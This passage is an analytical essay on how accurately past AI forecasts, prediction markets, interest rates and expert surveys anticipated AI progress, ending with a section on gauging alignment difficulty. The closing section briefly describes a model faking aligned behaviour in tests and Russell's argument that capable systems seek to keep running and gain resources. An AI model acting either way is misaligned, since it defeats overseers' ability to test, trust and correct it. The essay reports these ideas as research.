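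Six of the seven date questions that had resolved did so earlier than forecast. This seemed to show the opposite, but those seven had the same selection problem as the tournament's Olympiad question. Dillon therefore checked all 41 date questions and found eleven that forecasters had given at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Using the middle of each probability range, about seven of the eleven should have resolved, and four had. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (2022), a question about the programming olympiad, resolved in February 2025, earlier than the lower quartile of a forecast centred on November. This early resolution is also little evidence of bias without the questions that are still open.

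The forecasts' clearest fault was overconfidence. Of 16 questions about quantities, only two had answers inside the middle half of the forecast distribution, when well-calibrated forecasts would have had about eight. Eight answers showed faster progress than forecast and eight showed slower. Some of the errors had little to do with AI research. Bitcoin mining pushed up the price of graphics chips, and performance on some tasks hadn't improved because nobody seemed to have tried.

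Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, had meanwhile funded a larger set of Metaculus forecasts, with prizes for accuracy. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had clearly resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. Their forecasts for economic indicators, such as technology companies' share prices, were also slightly too high, though chance could explain that error.

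Prieto doubts that the evidence is good enough to conclude that AI was improving faster than expected while the world paid less attention than expected. One computing question concerned a list of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers posted in six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on the growth of the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

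The tournament forecasts were not very informative either. Prieto scored them on a logarithmic scale where a forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely gets zero. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Neither a shorter time to resolution nor a larger number of forecasters was associated with better scores, although every question had at least 25 forecasters. When forecasters overestimated the true value, they were often far off. The true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, although well-calibrated forecasts would have put it in the second range four times as often as in the first.

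The two analyses disagree less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of questions. Dillon's yes-or-no questions were mostly about whether someone would achieve something within weeks or months, and people often don't get round to things. Prieto's benchmark questions were about how high a score would go. Forecasters can overestimate how soon labs will produce a particular result and still underestimate how good the best systems will be.

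### The date of "weakly general" AI

In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, Anthony (2020) asked Metaculus users when a single AI system would pass four tests. The system would have to pass a demanding Turing test, identify what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam) from pictures of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

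| When | Median date | Wait |
|---|---|---:|
| Early 2022 | October 2042 | 20 years |
| April 2022 | 2033 | 11 years |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 | 3 years |
| Mid-2025 | May 2027 | 2 years |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | 2 years |

The dates for early 2022 and early 2023 come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) describes the fall to 2033, which took about a week and followed three advances, including OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. The two articles give different dates for 2020, though both could be right about different days. The Decoder puts the forecast at 2050 early that year, while Astral Codex Ten says it stood at 2033 at some point in 2020 and then moved later. The expected date appears to fall steadily if the history starts at 2050, but to rise and then come back down if it starts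 at 2033.

Metaculus's predicted wait for weak AGI fell by 17 years in about twelve months and then hardly changed. Leong (2023) reported in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that the wait was a little over two years in March 2023. In October 2025 it was still two years, although AI had improved enormously in between. Many AI researchers also kept giving the same number of years in the surveys.

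The question's wording is probably part of the explanation. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick was sharing an argument that AI had arguably passed every test except the video game. But the argument relied on results from three models, GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the question requires one system to pass all four tests. Companies also have little reason to train a leading model on a game from 1984. When Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* opened, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. One trader bet on "no" because of Montezuma's Revenge and the single-system rule, and mentioned no general doubt about AI.

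The Turing test criterion, which uses the standard of the silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, is also disputed. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that this was the hardest of the four tests because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. A separate question, Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), resolved as "ambiguous" in March 2025. According to Metaculus (2023), if people disagree about whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The question then resolves to the date when someone first described the system in public, which could be long before the vote.

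A forecaster's date on this question therefore depends on when they expect AI to have the abilities, whether they expect anyone to demonstrate them, and how they expect three people to vote. The fall from 2042 to 2026 is too large for expectations about the demonstration and the vote to explain. But they could explain the slip from October 2025 to October 2027, so that slip is weak evidence that forecasters had become less impressed with AI.

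### One medal, many prices

The Manifold market on the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, ran from 2022 until an AI won gold in July 2025. The table gives the surprisal of the medal at different prices.

| When | Price of "yes" | Bits |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early 2022 | 40% | 1.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 85% | 0.2 |
| About February 2025 | 91% | 0.1 |
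| Spring 2025 | 82% | 0.3 |
| Shortly before the July contest | 45% | 1.2 |

The price jumped after Google's silver-medal result in July 2024, beginning with a leaked report that its publisher retracted. It began to fall in the spring of 2025. The best language models had scored under 5% on the American olympiad, which has a similar format, and Google also said nothing about entering as the contest approached. People who discussed the result afterwards disagreed about the last price. One recalled about 40%, and another a drop from 50% to 26% within a week. At 26%, the surprisal is 1.9 bits.

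Mowshowitz wrote in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* that prediction markets had priced gold as unlikely. That was true in the final weeks, but five months earlier traders had put the odds at ten to one in favour. Mowshowitz also quotes Mikhail Samin, who had bet on gold in 2023 and said that the markets had been "incredibly underpriced, especially for the past year". But the price on this market was above 80% for much of that year.

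The 2022 price also calls for caution, since one trader reported in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* having single-handedly bet it down from 58% to 40%. Even 40% was far above Christiano's 8%, Yudkowsky's 16% and the 2.3% that superforecasters gave later that year. These forecasts vary so much that someone could pick one to argue either that gold was a shock or that it wasn't.

Analysts can prevent this by choosing the date before looking at the prices, based on the question they want to answer. Someone asking how surprising three years of progress was should use the price from 2022, and someone asking how surprising the announcement was should use the last price before it. An analyst with many markets can apply one rule to all of them, as Dillon did by reading each forecast a quarter of the way through.

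Even the last price depended on more than the chance that AI was good enough. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gave Google's AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if Google released a result, but he thought the company might not release one. A trader who accepted his 70% estimate and ignored language models would have arrived at a price of 26% by putting the chance of a release at 37%. The medal also depended on how other contestants did, since four solved problems had been enough for gold in three of the previous ten years and five had been needed in the others. After the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the five problems the winning models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

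### The wording of the contract

Several other markets covered what sounds like the same question. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, which had tighter rules and an August deadline, was at 69% around April 2025, when the older market was at about 82%. At about the same time, a "yes" contract on Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* cost 30 cents.

The difference in prices doesn't show that people betting real money were more sober than people betting mana, because the contracts had different rules. Kalshi relied on the organisers of two prize schemes to verify a win, while the older Manifold market needed only Christiano or Yudkowsky to acknowledge one. Polymarket's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025*, on which people traded about $1 million, also depended on prize schemes. One of them, the IMO Grand Challenge, had the open-source requirement that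 neither winning model met. Near the end of the year, months after both companies had announced gold, "yes" cost a tenth of a cent. Someone who read that price as the probability of AI winning gold would calculate a surprisal of 10 bits for something that had already happened.

The same thing happened a year later. In June 2026 "yes" cost 82 cents on Polymarket's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*. By August it had fallen to about 22 cents, even though RedNote's model had got a perfect score in July. Traders had presumably realised that the prize schemes might not confirm a win. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), which counted only models available to the public before the contest, resolved to "no" ten days after OpenAI's announcement.

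Small differences in a question's wording can change one person's forecast. Christiano explained on the older Manifold market that his 8% forecast was for a system built before the contest. He would have said 10% if a company could have attempted the 2025 problems at any time until December, and much higher if it could have used the problems of any past contest.

### When a price is not a belief

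A price is informative only if people have enough money and interest to correct it. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* describes weekly COVID-19 markets that Kalshi opened in 2021, which averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, one gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December, and they did. Most of the money on these sites goes to other topics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, sports accounted for 81% of Kalshi's monthly trading and 37% of Polymarket's. Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* had seven traders and was set to close in the year 3000.

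Long waits for settlement distort prices even in busy markets. Suppose a contract settles in five years, the site pays no interest, and Ana could earn 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar in five years is worth 82 cents to her now. If she thinks the event has a 50% chance, she will buy "yes" only below 41 cents, and she will buy "no" only if "yes" costs more than 59 cents. The price could therefore be anywhere between 41 and 59 cents even if everyone agreed on 50%.

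The effect is worse for unlikely events. If Ana thinks the chance is 2%, betting against the event is worth her while only if "yes" costs more than 19 cents, and trading fees raise that threshold. A price of 15 cents on a distant AI milestone may therefore mean that a few enthusiasts bought "yes" and nobody found it worthwhile to bet against them. Manifold has reduced the problem by offering its users loans against their bets, but they bet with mana, which is play money, so they lose less by being careless.

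Some traders know more than the public. Drew reports in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of Polymarket accounts bet in December 2025 that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th. The company released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts made over $13,000 between them. Nobody has shown that the traders had inside information. If they had it, their bets made the price more accurate but less useful for judging what outsiders could have foreseen.

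Prediction markets are least informative about disasters. A contract that pays $1 if AI kills everyone is worthless to its owner even if it wins, so its price would stay near zero however worried people were. The same problem affects contracts on powerful AI in general. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 20% chance of powerful AI by 2030, and that half of those cases would end in a catastrophe that leaves him unable to spend his winnings. He then weighs a 10% chance of winning money he can use against an 80% chance of losing, and buys only below about 11 cents. An observer who reads that price as Ben's forecast would underestimate it by nearly half and miss the chance of catastrophe, which is the part that matters for risk.

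### Interest rates as a record of expectations

Most people have never traded on an AI market, but nearly everyone decides how much to save. Halperin, Mazlish and Chow (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that expectations about transformative AI should therefore show up in interest rates. ("EMH" is the efficient market hypothesis, that prices reflect the available information.) People have less reason to save now if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, and those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. Either expectation makes lenders scarcer, so real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise.

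A standard formula in economics expresses both effects:

*r* = *ρ* + *θg* + *h*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. It would be 11% if people expected growth of 10%, or 8% if they instead expected a 5% yearly chance of extinction.

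Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, when Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first wrote about them. The three economists gave two possible explanations: either transformative AI was unlikely within those 30 to 50 years, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. They later developed the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Under either explanation, the people who set long-term interest rates were not acting as if they expected transformative AI soon, so someone correcting for hindsight doesn't at first need to know which one is right.

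Low interest rates are good evidence that investors did not think transformative AI was nearly certain, but weak evidence that they gave it less than a 20% chance. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that, before a 30-year bond matures, AI will make its final payment worthless to them because they are dead or everyone is immensely rich. They will pay 20% less for the bond, which raises its yield by only about 0.7 percentage points a year over 30 years. A 50% chance raises it by about 2.3 points. Government borrowing, ageing populations and central banks can easily move rates by 0.7 points, so the effect of a 20% chance would be hard to detect.

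Economists also dispute whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will matter less later, as the argument for higher rates requires. But if growth brings new things that people would pay a great deal for, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, people may want to save more to afford them.

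The extinction half of the argument is weak for a different reason: people who fear a catastrophe may keep saving because their plans matter only if they survive. Under the formula they should still save less, since survival has become less likely, but whether frightened people actually do is a question about psychology.

A few well-informed investors also can't easily correct a mistaken interest rate. An investor who expects an AI boom can bet that long-term bonds will fall in price, but profits only once other investors come to agree, which may take years. An investor who expects extinction can borrow and spend, but will never make money from being right.

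## Choosing which forecasts to count

A collection of forecasts can mislead even if every forecast in it is genuine and correctly scored. In the autumn of 2026, people reviewing much the same period of AI progress reached different conclusions. Some concluded that almost everyone had expected too little, others that most of the loudest predictions had failed, and others that the most influential forecasts had predicted far too much. All of them had real records to support their conclusions, but they counted different forecasts.

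### Opposite verdicts on one period

Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Most of the recent numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, to which Todd belongs. Experts, superforecasters and the public all answered the same questions, so no group could look better by choosing easier ones. The underestimates extended beyond benchmark scores to revenue and use at work. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

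The verdict on company leaders is less well supported, because they did not answer the panel's questions and Todd judges them by their public statements instead. He writes that anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. But if something takes eighteen months instead of six, progress is running at a third of the predicted pace. By the same measure, progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario.

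*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, reached a much harsher verdict. It grades eleven of "the loudest public predictions about AI" against their deadlines. Five had settled by September, and only one of those had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by then. Both men influence investment and policy, so it is useful to know that their predictions failed. However, the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, so a forecast that Todd calls slightly too optimistic can count as a failure there.

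The Ledger's one success is also doubtful. It credits Yudkowsky with predicting an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, but he had put the chance at just over 16%.

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it can show that eminent people have been confidently wrong about AI since the 1950s, but not how often. The Archive also sets some of the deadlines itself. For example, the AI researcher Andrew Ng said in 2016 that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future", and the Archive sets the deadline for this at 2021.

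The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, avoids the problem of missing successes. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades all of them. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly did and 23 failed. Even with a complete list, the success rate depends on how one counts partial successes. Of the ten predictions from 2025, two came true, five partly did and three failed. The success rate is 20% if partial successes count for nothing, 45% if they count as half and 70% if they count in full.

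### Benchmarks and real work

A month after Todd, Naam (2026) made the opposite case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that AI does far worse on real research work than benchmark-based forecasts imply. Naam, a futurist known for early forecasts of cheap solar power, had already argued against a rapid AI takeoff in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

Naam estimated the length of task that an AI completes 80% of the time, using figures that OpenAI and Google had published about how AI performed on their own staff's tasks. He compared these estimates with the METR time horizons predicted from the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The predicted horizons were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. The horizons in the AI 2027 scenario were 111 and 114 times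 as long, respectively.

He also gives larger ratios, of 133 and 177, using a predicted horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September. Dividing that horizon by the ratios gives real horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare like with like.

Naam's strongest point is that a benchmark needs tasks a machine can grade, which leaves out much of the mess of real work. In notes on the limits of time horizons, METR's own staff agree that their tasks need less background knowledge and have clearer goals than real ones (METR, 2026). AI companies can also train their models on anything a machine can grade, so it is hard to build such a test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance.

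In November METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. One task was to design new tests of AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed tests useful, though performance on some other kinds of task was still growing exponentially.

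OpenAI's data can support a verdict of either fast or slow progress. The company published the data in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of this table. The last two rows are rough estimates that assume the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length.

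| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length with 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length with 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the task length doubled about every five months, slightly slower than the four months in METR's original chart. At 80% success, it would double about every year and a half. The agents got much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but hardly more reliable on short ones. The 80% estimates are less certain because they extend the trend to tasks much shorter than two hours. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing tasks better.

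Critics of Naam objected that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, an 80% success rate overall would require 94% on the rest, a much stricter test than METR's. Under the same assumptions, the task length at which 80% of possible tasks succeed would be 33 minutes in October instead of 16. That would halve the gap, but a 33-fold gap would still be about 16-fold.

The results also depend on which tasks one counts. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Counting only unaided successes would give a much lower success rate for tasks of that length.

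The success rates on OpenAI's internal tasks show that a benchmark trend is a bad forecast of ordinary research work. They can't show that progress was slower than people in general expected, because nobody seems to have registered a forecast of them. This is compatible with the finding that Todd's panel, which forecast the benchmarks themselves, guessed too low. Even Naam says that the forecasters he criticises have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

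### How a record becomes selective

People remember and repeat bold claims. Suppose a thousand researchers estimate when some event will happen. They are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years. If journalists quote only the fifty earliest dates, the quoted dates will be about 21 years too early on average. A reader who finds those fifty in an archive will conclude that the field always overpromises, even though the average estimate was right.

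Sceptics are harder to include because they often give no date. Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that there was no evidence that Anthropic's Mythos model was an important step towards broad superintelligence, and that nobody knew whether the trends would continue. These are reasonable objections, but no later result could prove them wrong, so a comparison of forecasts will leave them out. Marcus made a claim that was easier to test when he called a July 2025 prediction about AI and mathematics by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few who foresaw what happened. The number of years a sceptic has been right means little, because someone who says every year that a breakthrough is not imminent will be right until the year it happens.

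People also write questions about the areas where AI is advancing. The 2016 survey of AI researchers asked about folding laundry and playing Angry Birds, where progress turned out to be slow, whereas Todd's comparison relies heavily on hard mathematics, programming and revenue, where it was fast. Choosing fast-moving subjects makes AI as a whole seem to advance faster than it does. It makes forecasters look too cautious only if they didn't account for how fast those subjects were moving.

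The choice of survey matters even on fast-moving subjects. The AI Digest respondents also forecast hard benchmarks, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concluded that their median forecasts were mostly close to the actual results.

The scorer may also have chosen the question. Gear Live (2026) notes that when OpenAI assessed its progress towards an AI system for research tasks, the company had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade.

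#### Early and late results

A forecast can be scored sooner if the event happens early than if it happens late. Suppose Ana thinks each of twenty events is equally likely to happen at any time in the next ten years, so her median for each is five years away. She is right, and two events happen every year. After three years, six events have happened, all earlier than her median. Someone who looks only at those six will conclude that Ana always expects events too late. Ten months before the forecast was due, Cotra published her finding that she had underestimated AI. That finding carries some of this risk, though she had a strong early measurement to support it.

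The effect is often reversed for bold claims with deadlines, because the boldest tend to have the shortest deadlines, so their failures are known first. AI Forecast Ledger left six open predictions out of its score and rated three of them as on track. If those three come true before any of the others settle, the success rate will rise from one in five to four in eight.

The date when someone stops counting also matters. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote in August 2025 that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by then. Instead, time horizons were doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about 210 days but slower than the most optimistic arguments had suggested. A verdict reached in August 2025 would therefore have been harsher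 on optimists than one reached in October 2026.

### How much of the early hype was real

The usual argument for ignoring forecasts of powerful AI is that researchers have promised it since the 1950s and have always been wrong. Muehlhauser (2016), a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, tested this claim by finding the original sources of famous predictions and reading the predictions in context.

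In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Collections of failed predictions, including the Archive, usually quote only this sentence. But in the same passage Simon wrote that people would keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. He expected people to do somewhat less of an organisation's day-to-day work and more maintenance of the system that did it. His forecast was still optimistic, but it is unclear whether he meant anything like human-level AI.

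A second famous quotation may be invented. In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained clear errors. It called Alan Turing "Ronald Turing" and said that a robot that could barely manage straight corridors could explore the moon for months. A researcher who had spent time with the reporter said that the reporter described demonstrations that never took place. The Archive still lists the prediction as Minsky's.

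Minsky's denial does not settle what he expected. In an interview published in 1997, he recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "from four to four hundred years". The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981, after the early optimism had failed. He may have remembered correctly, or hindsight may have led him to remember being more cautious than he was.

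Other predictions are still optimistic when read in context. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to improve their own design explosively around 1978. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". But these men were not typical of the field. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

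Muehlhauser also found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as something they might see soon. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial jobs such as configuring computer orders. So the record contains one period, from about 1956 to 1973, in which some leading researchers expected human-level AI within decades, rather than an unbroken series of failed promises. About 70% of the predictions in one widely used collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. People in such groups influence one another, so their errors are far from independent.

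### Separate tallies for separate subjects

In 2016 the deep-learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a failure because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows that the advice was bad, but Hinton's prediction was about how well machines would read scans, and hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if machines read scans better. Testing the prediction requires comparing the accuracy of machines and radiologists in 2021.

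Forecasts about capabilities, revenue, employment and politics should be counted separately because different things drive them. A score on a mathematics test depends mainly on what AI companies build. Revenue also depends on prices and customers, and employment depends on how employers reorganise work, on regulation and on demand for the service. Averaging the results would hide that Todd and most other forecasters were much too cautious about mathematics but right that the economy would look largely normal by now.

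Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters have done much better on technology than on politics and culture. The main evidence is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, wrote in 2021. He foresaw chatbots, models that write notes to themselves as they reason, and AI agents. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, an internet split into ideological camps, and AI that shifted people's political views. By his own account, propaganda grew less than he had feared, and he was probably wrong about persuasion. AI 2027 follows a similar pattern, and its wrong predictions include a merger of China's AI projects.

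Nardo's explanation is that AI capabilities have followed steady trends that anyone could extend, while there is no such trend for how voters will react to an accident or whether two governments will negotiate. This is plausible, but the evidence is a selection of claims from two scenarios with the same lead author, and how Nardo sorted those claims is debatable. The successes Nardo calls mostly technical include the prediction that companies would shape what chatbots say about their feelings, which is at least partly cultural.

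The State of AI Report gives a fuller count, which supports Nardo only weakly. With half credit for partial successes, its predictions scored 75% on industry, 63% on research and 38% on geopolitics. But only four predictions were about geopolitics, and the six about policy scored 67%. Combining the related subjects gives 67% for industry and research (26 predictions) and 55% for policy and geopolitics (10 predictions). Changing one grade in the second group would move its score by up to ten points.

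Many of the report's failed predictions came true later. One, made in 2018, was that access to Asian chipmakers would become part of the US-China trade war within a year. That prediction missed its deadline, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, notes that each of the main claims about imminent superintelligence combines a view about direction with a view about speed and scale. It is fair to score the two separately if the claim about direction also has a deadline, because a claim that something will happen eventually can never fail.

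### Choosing the sample first

The best protection against a selective record is to choose the archive and the questions before looking at the outcomes. A reader in 2026 already knows many of the outcomes, so the choice should follow a mechanical rule, such as "every AI question this panel answered in its first year". If that gives too many questions, the reader can take a random sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) includes an appendix of results for every question, so this kind of count is possible for the early surveys.

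The scorer should then sort the questions by subject and record what each forecast implied for the scoring date, including for questions that are still open. In the example of the twenty events, Ana gave each event a 30% chance of happening within three years, which implies six events in total, and six happened. She seems to expect too little only when the fourteen open questions are left out.

Before the deadline of a question about a record score, a check can show that a forecast was too low but not that it was too high, because the record can still rise. The scorer should therefore wait for the deadline unless the forecasters also gave probabilities for the earlier date.

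Some grading choices will remain arguable, such as how to treat partial successes or whether human help disqualifies a result. The scorer should decide these in advance if possible, and otherwise publish the result under each reasonable choice. A range such as "between 20% and 70%, depending on partial credit" shows readers how much the grading matters.

### When nobody made a forecast

For many past developments, nobody wrote down a probability, but research proposals, budgets, lecture notes and letters from before the event may still show what people expected. A company that planned to hire 200 people to label data by hand probably did not expect software to do the job that year. The same sampling rule applies to these texts, since it is easy to search them for a sentence that fits the outcome. Enthusiasts also write more about the future than people who think nothing will change, so the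 texts that survive may be more optimistic than the field was.

It is harder to reconstruct what a careful reader should have concluded. Muehlhauser tried to imagine how he would have judged the early optimism about AI at the time. He guessed that he would have found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms persuasive, but he could not be confident because he already knew which side had turned out to be right.

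A language model trained only on text from before a certain date can't show what people expected then, because nobody held the forecasts it produces. For example, someone could ask a model whose training text ended in mid-2021 how likely an AI was to pass 50% on the MATH benchmark within a year. Its answer would be at best one estimate of what the written evidence supported, and the model's forecasting skill would also need checking. Up to mid-2026, professional forecasters still beat AI systems in live tournaments, and the claims that AI had caught up relied mostly on tests with questions that were already resolved.

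Such tests are vulnerable to leakage, where information from after the cut-off reaches the model. A newer model can't substitute for one with an early cut-off, because telling it to ignore later information works poorly, as it did with Fischhoff's students. Stated cut-off dates can be wrong, and developers may add later material when they train a model to follow instructions. A model that can search the web may also find pages with an old date but newer text. For example, Epoch AI's article on the 2025 forecasts includes a benchmark result that its staff corrected after publication.

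Leakage, like hindsight bias, makes past events look less surprising than they were. Suppose 100 surprising events all happened, and a model without leaks would have given each a 10% chance. If leaks raise the model's answers for 20 of them to 95%, the average rises to 27%, even though the other 80 answers are unchanged.

A question can also leak information about what happened later. Few people in 2021 would have asked about a particular benchmark unless they had reason to think it would matter, and anyone asked about an obscure company can guess that it became important. Adding equally specific questions about things that never happened makes such hints less useful.

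Researchers should test a model on questions with archived forecasts before relying on its reconstructions. For example, the model with the 2021 cut-off could forecast scores on the four benchmarks in that year's contest. If its forecast for MATH were close to the true 50%, it might be a better forecaster than the people were, but researchers should first check for leakage. Asking it about events after its cut-off would help, since a model that describes them accurately has been exposed to later text.

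## Recovering what people expected about the difficulty of alignment

Most archived AI forecasts are about what systems can do. Arguments about risk also depend on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend. People have disagreed for two decades about how difficult this will be, and after each new result some say they expected it. These claims are harder to check than similar claims about capabilities, because hardly anyone registered a forecast that the result could confirm or refute.

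### Why alignment is harder to score than capability

An exam score shows roughly what share of similar questions an AI can answer, but nobody has an equivalent scale for alignment. Developers can count how often a model lies in a particular test, but they have no agreed way to combine lying, ignoring instructions and hiding its aims into one number. They also disagree about how far good behaviour in today's models predicts good behaviour in much more capable ones. Someone who said in 2015 that alignment would be hard may have been thinking of aligning a chatbot or of aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.

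Early predictions also seldom had dates. "Alignment is very hard" could mean that researchers need five more years or fifty, and nothing can contradict it while the problem remains open. "Alignment will turn out to be easy" can't be contradicted either, as long as nothing terrible has happened.

A success in alignment may also be only apparent. In Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, who then co-led an alignment team at OpenAI, contrasted a model that honestly tries to help with one that pretends to help while wanting something else. Both could behave identically in a test. A capable model with the wrong aims could fake good conduct, whereas a weak model can't fake skill at mathematics. A failed alignment test is therefore immediately informative, but a pass is provisional until someone can rule out pretence. Leike said he worried less about systems being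 insufficiently aligned than about people not knowing how aligned they were. He imagined experts who remain uneasy about a model while each week of delay costs its developer a billion dollars.

### What the surveys of AI researchers asked

The surveys that Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022 and 2023 presented an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell wrote that if a system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme, so "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". He also argued that a capable system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it succeed at its task. Respondents said whether this was an important problem, how valuable it was to work on it at the time, and how hard it was compared with other problems in AI.

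In the most recent of these surveys, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), about 1,300 researchers answered each question. Among them, 54% called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. 57% thought it was harder than other AI problems, while 13% thought it was easier. Working on it was more valuable than working on other problems according to 31%, and less valuable according to 30%.

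In 2016, only 39% of the AI researchers surveyed put the problem in the top two categories of importance, and 63% thought work on it was less valuable than other AI research. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. The 2022 survey closed before ChatGPT came out, so anyone who remembers ChatGPT as the moment when AI researchers began to support safety research is mistaken. Their forecasts of high-level machine intelligence, by contrast, changed mostly after 2022.

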